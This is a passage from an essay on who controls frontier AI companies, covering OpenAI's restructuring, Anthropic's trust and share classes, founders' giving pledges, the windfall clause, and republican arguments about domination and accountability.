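No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose, but the outcome shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce this kind of promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over ten years, giving a reason each time and keeping some of the old safeguards. A donor who sues at the first stage has little harm to point to, and one who waits until the change is obvious may have missed the deadline. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, since he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. The attorneys general had no such interest, and they got more from OpenAI by negotiating than he did by going to trial.

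### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside and chose a different one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people who have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect part of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who worked on the trust, describes the original timetable, under which the trustees would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trustees would elect a majority within four years.

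Anthropic kept that promise on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that in early October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. But one of those four seats was vacant, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

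Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company files before such a sale, describes the Trust's powers after the listing. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It has no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on the company's profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace enough directors to change the decision.

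A second special share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Selling more stock cannot dilute this voting power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

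The founders had no extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Its sources said the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. That fear is reasonable, because investors who had paid $81.3 billion for new shares might well vote for faster releases. But the founders could have guarded against this by giving the extra votes to the Trust. They gave them to themselves instead, so the public has to trust these seven people somewhat more than before.

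It is unclear who would win if the founders and the Trust fell out. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees get a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could defeat the Trust by voting with the founders, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. The rules would also restrain the founders, who would need the employees' support. However, most of those employees own stock and might side with the founders who made them rich.

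The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders can't check exactly how large a majority it takes to change it. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 there were four, with one seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve
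- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic intends the Trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of these four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 and now helps oversee OpenAI.

There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or stopping anything the founders wanted. It may have influenced them privately, or agreed with them. OpenAI's board also looked powerful, but when it tried to use its power, it turned out to have less than it seemed.

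### The founders' 80%

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion in total, which would leave each with about $4 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan got to know each other as doctoral students on a car journey, when they discussed which charities could do the most good.

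Nothing obliges Anthropic's founders to keep their giving pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the recipients, the amounts or the timing. The pledges are also untested, because the founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Meanwhile, the pledged sum has become much larger, and was worth just under $80 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

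The founders would give up a great deal of money by keeping the pledge, but almost no power. Because the Class F share carries its votes separately, they could give away 98% of their stock, Lichtenberg writes, and still have their say over the controlling vote. Even if all seven keep the pledge fully, that will be evidence about their greed, but hardly any evidence about whether they would give up control.

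Two other sources of money at Anthropic are further along. The company has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic still owns the fund, however, and has given no timetable for spending it. About half of the staff have joined a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they donate. *TechCrunch* estimated their pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. Donors can't take their gifts back, but no rule sets a deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

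The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has the legal power to replace its directors, so it could act as a check on the company. The Public Benefit Fund could not do this at Anthropic, because it owns a twentieth of the company, its shares carry no votes, and it answers to Anthropic. The two are comparable as sources of charity.

### Google, Meta and xAI

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards, including an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

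In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The blog post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, mentioned a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. This is an example of the race claim, because Google gave competition as part of its reason for dropping the promise. Google's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders could not have stopped the change.

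Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta and has never offered to share control of it. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes through a private company which, like Anthropic's fund, can also invest or pay for political work. His most important commitment for AI was to open models, which he had presented as a protection against any one company controlling the technology. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it kept the weights private. Zuckerberg had never made a binding promise, and there are good safety reasons for caution. But he has not proposed another safeguard against concentrated power.

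Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal purpose beyond profit. Of these companies, xAI had made the fewest promises about control, and its benefit status was the main one. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, about a year after its founding. By then, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. He still controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

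### A promise with numbers in it

Most of these promises were vague enough that a company could reinterpret them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more precise one in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Long before it became enormously rich, an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits above a certain share of world output. In the proposal's example, the rates rise in steps, like income tax. The dollar figures here assume world output of $110 trillion a year.

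| Slice of yearly profit | As a share of world output | Portion given away |
|---|---|---|
| First $110 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $11 trillion | Over 10% | 50% |

A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would give nothing from the first $110 billion, $9.9 billion from the next $990 billion and $180 billion from the last $900 billion. The total would be about $190 billion, which is 9.5% of its profit, or $23 for every person on Earth. A company with $20 trillion in profit would give about $6.5 trillion, or $780 per person.

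Companies are likely to accept the clause only if they sign early, while the profits it covers are a remote possibility. At that stage the promise costs little and may win the company some goodwill, but once the profits are likely, signing means giving up a fortune. The 2021 analysis by Bova and colleagues adds a reason for competitors to sign together, because sharing the prize makes the race less dangerous.

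A precise promise can still fail if a company reinvests everything it earns, because it might report no profit for years while becoming steadily more powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing yet, because even their revenue was below $110 billion a year at their third-quarter 2026 rates. A company could also move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed. The clause covers only money, so a company could pay everything it owed and keep complete control of its AI.

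No leading AI company has signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent, since it too would have sent extreme gains to the public, but OpenAI abolished it. The OpenAI Foundation's right to more shares after a tenfold rise in the share price preserves a little of the idea. Similarly, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase would bring five additions and leave the fund with about 15% of Anthropic. But the board is only permitted to add the shares, whereas a windfall clause would require the company to pay.

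## Would benevolent private control be acceptable?

Some philosophers think something would still be wrong even if an AI company kept every promise it had made and the person who controlled it governed kindly for the rest of his life. They argue that even if he ended poverty, let people say what they liked and never punished his critics, everyone else would be free only as long as he allowed it.

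### The kindly master

This objection comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Roman republicans held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. Even if the master never gave an order, the slave could do as he pleased only because the master let him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) calls this relationship domination. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. Freedom as non-domination means not being subject to such power.

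Pettit reaches this view by comparing three ideas of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that people were free unless something stopped them from doing what they wanted. A prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, which seems absurd. Isaiah Berlin avoided this by requiring that every option be an open door, even those a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. If a doorkeeper lets you through every door because he likes you, you still depend on his goodwill.

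If a controller's power were secure, everyone else's choices would depend on the controller's permission. People might not know this at the time. Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that someone may learn only afterwards that another person had this power over them. A company that secretly kept the ability to override the AI that a country's police relied on would dominate that country's citizens even if it never used that ability.

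Pettit does not object to every inequality. He thinks people should be secure enough in basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and choice of work, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This "eyeball test" would allow an AI founder to own several yachts but not to have the power to decide who may speak.

### Does unused power matter?

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, objects that if the mere possibility of interference takes away freedom, nobody can ever be free, because other people could always band together against them. Pettit replies that someone who can interfere whenever he likes is different from someone who might one day gain that ability. Your neighbours could overpower you if they organised, but until they do, no group has that power over you.

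By this standard, today's AI companies do not yet dominate the public in the way a controller of superintelligence would. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses an earlier definition of Pettit's, which requires the powerful agent to be able to interfere "with impunity". OpenAI and Anthropic can't do that while courts and regulators can punish them. How much the public should worry about future domination depends on how likely it is.

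Kolodny thinks the real evil is ranking below another person, so goodwill matters more on his view. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald meant well and regretted having this power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, while his own would remain until the law changed. Amodei's discomfort with his power would similarly matter on Kolodny's view but not on Pettit's. But this is Pettit's account of an opponent. Kolodny also wants officials to answer to citizens, so he would probably not accept a ruler who merely felt bad about ruling.

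A consequentialist would reply that survival matters more than who could, in theory, interfere with whom. Suppose a future in which people govern themselves is worth 1, and an equally comfortable future under a kind controller is worth 1 − *d*, where *d* is what people lose by having a master. If giving him control raises the chance of avoiding extinction from *p* to *q*, it is worth doing when

*d* < 1 − *p*/*q*

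*d* must be below about 11% if the chance rises from 80% to 90%, and below 44% if it rises from 50% to 90%. Both bargains would be acceptable to someone who sees little difference between a contented subject and a citizen, but not to someone who would rather die than have a master.

If a controller could pay everyone $130,000 a year, many people who now live on a few dollars a day would gladly accept a kind master along with the money. Pettit himself accepts that freedom is not the only thing worth wanting, but he thinks non-domination may be enough to guide the design of a just state.

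The argument from survival is strong in an emergency. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with crises, normally for no more than six months, until Sulla and Caesar took the office without that limit. Nobody could make a controller with secure power step down once the danger had passed. Survival therefore justifies permanent control only if the danger is permanent, as it might be if anyone could build a superweapon at home. The argument from wealth is weaker, because a controller could pay everyone $130,000 a year and still let them vote him out.

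### Taking power without asking

A benevolent controller might also have wronged people by the way it gained power. If one project suddenly became strong enough to overrule every government, company and citizen, it would take away power they had held. Many might be pleased with what the project did next, but they would not have consented to losing that power. According to the legitimacy argument, taking power without consent counts against such a project however good its aims are.

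Persuasion and trade differ from force because other people can refuse. A woman who wants the world to become vegetarian may write books about it, or open a popular restaurant and spend the profits on her campaign. If she used a superintelligence to force everyone to stop eating meat, they could not refuse.

AI companies are a harder case, since they gain much of their power by trading. If a farmer's neighbours each sold her a strip of land at a fair price until she owned every road out of the village, every sale would be voluntary, but nobody would have agreed to need her permission to leave. Villagers who never sold her anything would need it too. A company that built superintelligence with its customers' money would be in a similar position. Its customers would have agreed only to pay for a chatbot or a coding assistant, and most of the world's people would have made no agreement with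 the company.

An international project would be more legitimate than private control if citizens supported it and could oversee it. But if AI advanced very quickly, there might be no time to ask for their support. Leaders might also have to act without legitimacy if the only alternative was a catastrophe. Even then, leaders who admitted what they were taking from everyone else would probably have looked harder for another way, so they would be easier to trust than leaders who saw nothing wrong with taking it.

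### Carnegie's trustee

The nearest real example of benevolent private control is probably large-scale philanthropy, in which rich people decide what would be good for the public. In its classic defence, *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889), the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued that a rich man should treat his surplus wealth as a trust fund for the community, using his "superior wisdom, experience, and ability to administer" to do more for the poor than they could do for themselves. Carnegie wanted the law to let people build fortunes, but he thought it a disgrace to die with one.

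An ordinary trustee manages money for other people, who can sue him if he does it badly. Carnegie's trustee appoints himself, decides what the poor need and answers to none of them. Altman's 2015 plan for five people to decide how to use AI "for the good of the world" relied on the same idea.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks democracies should scrutinise such gifts as they would any other use of power. In a Pocket interview about his book *Just Giving*, he called big philanthropy "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized". A company with bad products loses customers and a politician with bad policies may lose votes, but a foundation that funds a bad idea may lose nothing.

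Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, disagreed with Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026. Berger argued that large gifts are much like small ones, and that people should be free to pursue their own idea of a good world. Reich answered with the example of Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, then deciding to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money.

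Berger also pointed out that elected governments neglect those who can't vote for them. The people a malaria vaccine would save can't vote in American elections, and neither can farm animals. A benevolent controller of AI might care about foreigners whom a president could ignore without losing votes.

Reich wants to keep foundations. Because they don't have to please voters or customers, they can pay for experiments that take decades and may fail. If an experiment succeeds, he thinks the foundation should ask the public to adopt it, usually through a legislature. But he has found that many foundations are too cautious to experiment this way well. A reply to him, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, argues that foundations face informal pressure even without formal accountability, much as unelected judges pay attention to public opinion.

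Neither defence would work for a controller with secure power. A legislature can ignore a foundation's favourite curriculum, and public opinion restrains foundations partly because they need other people's cooperation. But the controller could run an experiment on everyone at once, and the public could not refuse.

### How much have the pledgers given?

Philanthropy also offers some evidence on whether very rich people keep promises nobody can enforce. In 2010 Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth during life or by will. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg have signed it, according to The American Bazaar.

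The most detailed count is the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, from July 2025. The institute, which wants higher taxes on wealth, divided each signer's gifts by those gifts plus their remaining wealth. It counted each couple or family as one signer. Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 32 were still billionaires, 11 were alive but no longer billionaires, and 14 had died.

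Only one living couple from that group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62%. Of the 22 American signers from any year who had died, eight had kept the pledge, though some estates were still unsettled. The combined wealth of the 32 remaining billionaires had grown 166% since 2010, after inflation. They would have needed to give another $367 billion to reach half, which implies they had given about 16% so far.

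These signers have not necessarily broken their word, because they can still leave the money in their wills. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pledge called the study misleading because it excluded gifts to foundations. But the institute's estimate of $206 billion in total gifts includes $164 billion to private foundations. One donor can also change the total substantially. Buffett is giving $140 billion to his family's foundations (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett is handing $140 billion to his family's foundations*), about two thirds as much as all the original signers had given by 2025.

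The 16% is far more than the 1% that would make everyone well off if AI multiplied world output a thousandfold, so the record does not show that billionaires are too selfish to give the small share needed. But it does show that a voluntary promise does little to bind them. Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* reports that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, quietly withdrew in 2024, and that Larry Ellison of Oracle amended his commitment. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, reports that the investor Peter Thiel has been urging others to leave.

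Donors also keep control of much of what they give. About 80% of the original signers' gifts went to private foundations, which donors and their families often run. In 2023 the living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, well above the legal minimum of about 5%, but donors can still decide who gets the money. Buffett (2010), in *My Philanthropic Pledge*, wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by giving away 99% of his wealth. Giving up the right to choose the recipients would be a different kind of sacrifice, which signers don't promise to make.

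### From trust to accountability

Trusting a controller means expecting him to behave well. He is accountable only if other people can do something when he doesn't. Pettit's account of how citizens can control a state suggests four powers that the public would need:

- To see: outsiders can find out what instructions the AI follows and who changed them.
- To contest: people whom a decision harms can safely challenge it before someone the controller did not choose.
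- To correct: a court, legislature or regulator can reverse the decision or stop the AI.
- To remove: others can replace the controller, and the AI then obeys the successor.

The condition about obedience is necessary because an AI loyal to one person might keep obeying him after a court had dismissed him, whereas a deposed king's soldiers could change sides.

Even when power is accountable, some people will not get their way. Pettit's standard is that people who dislike a decision should have reason to think it was just tough luck. A family may hate living next to a new prison, but if officials chose the site through a fair procedure that the family helped to control, the family need not conclude that the officials were hostile to them. A kind controller might choose the same site for equally good reasons, but the family would have to take those reasons on trust.

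Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object to Pettit's idea that the people should control the state, since anyone strong enough to check a controller might seem to become the new master. Pettit answers that a group can have the power to prevent something without having the power to do whatever it likes. Drivers prevent collisions together by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't give them a joint plan to attack cyclists. The same reasoning favours giving an AI company's overseers narrow powers, such as halting a release or dismissing a director, but no power to give the AI orders.

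Overseers also must understand what they oversee. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of independent central banks, which are acceptable partly because legislators can monitor them and change their mandates. It is unclear how anyone could contest the decisions of a superintelligence far more capable than its overseers. The overseers would at least need capable AI of their own that the controller could not tamper with.

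### Founders, foundations and governments

The table compares how far the public, or someone acting for it, has the four powers today.

| | Founder-controlled firm | Foundation-controlled firm | Elected government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **See** | Partly, through regulators, leaks and any required filings | Partly, with charity tax returns as well | Mostly, except for state secrets |
| **Contest** | Customers can leave and injured people can sue | The same, and an attorney general can defend the charity's purpose | Yes, in the courts, the press and the streets |
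| **Correct** | Courts and regulators can, within the law | They can, and so can the foundation | Courts and legislatures can |
| **Remove** | Rarely without the founder's consent | The foundation can replace the firm's directors, but voters can't replace the foundation's | Voters can, at elections |

A founder-controlled firm's greatest weakness is that its leader is hard to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that even without a controlling founder, a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore them. Even if the shareholders kept control, they would still be a small part of society. The public's other powers over such a firm depend mostly on courts, regulators and customers, and these would all fail together if the firm no longer had to obey or please anyone. Founder control does have one advantage today, because a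 careful founder can refuse investors who want to skip a safety test.

A foundation can restrain investors in the same way, and may stay careful after the founder has gone. But its directors often choose their own successors, and its wealth may depend on the company's success. Even an attorney general would struggle to hold the directors to a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity, because they could defend almost any decision as an attempt to do so.

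An elected government does best on all four tests, but elections can be years apart, and a majority can keep outvoting the same minority. Officials may also use AI to escape control. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could make states despotic by strengthening surveillance, or weaken them until private groups with AGI had more authority than the state.

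Elections also make a government accountable only to its own voters. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If their government controlled a superintelligence that no other country could resist, the other 96% would be subject to a government they could not vote out, however well American democracy worked.

A benevolent controller might fear that his successor would be worse and so refuse to let the public remove him. The fear is reasonable, since voters have sometimes chosen terrible leaders, but a tyrant could give the same reason for staying. The controller could better guard against a bad successor by first limiting what the AI would do for anyone, including himself, and then letting the public choose who instructs it.
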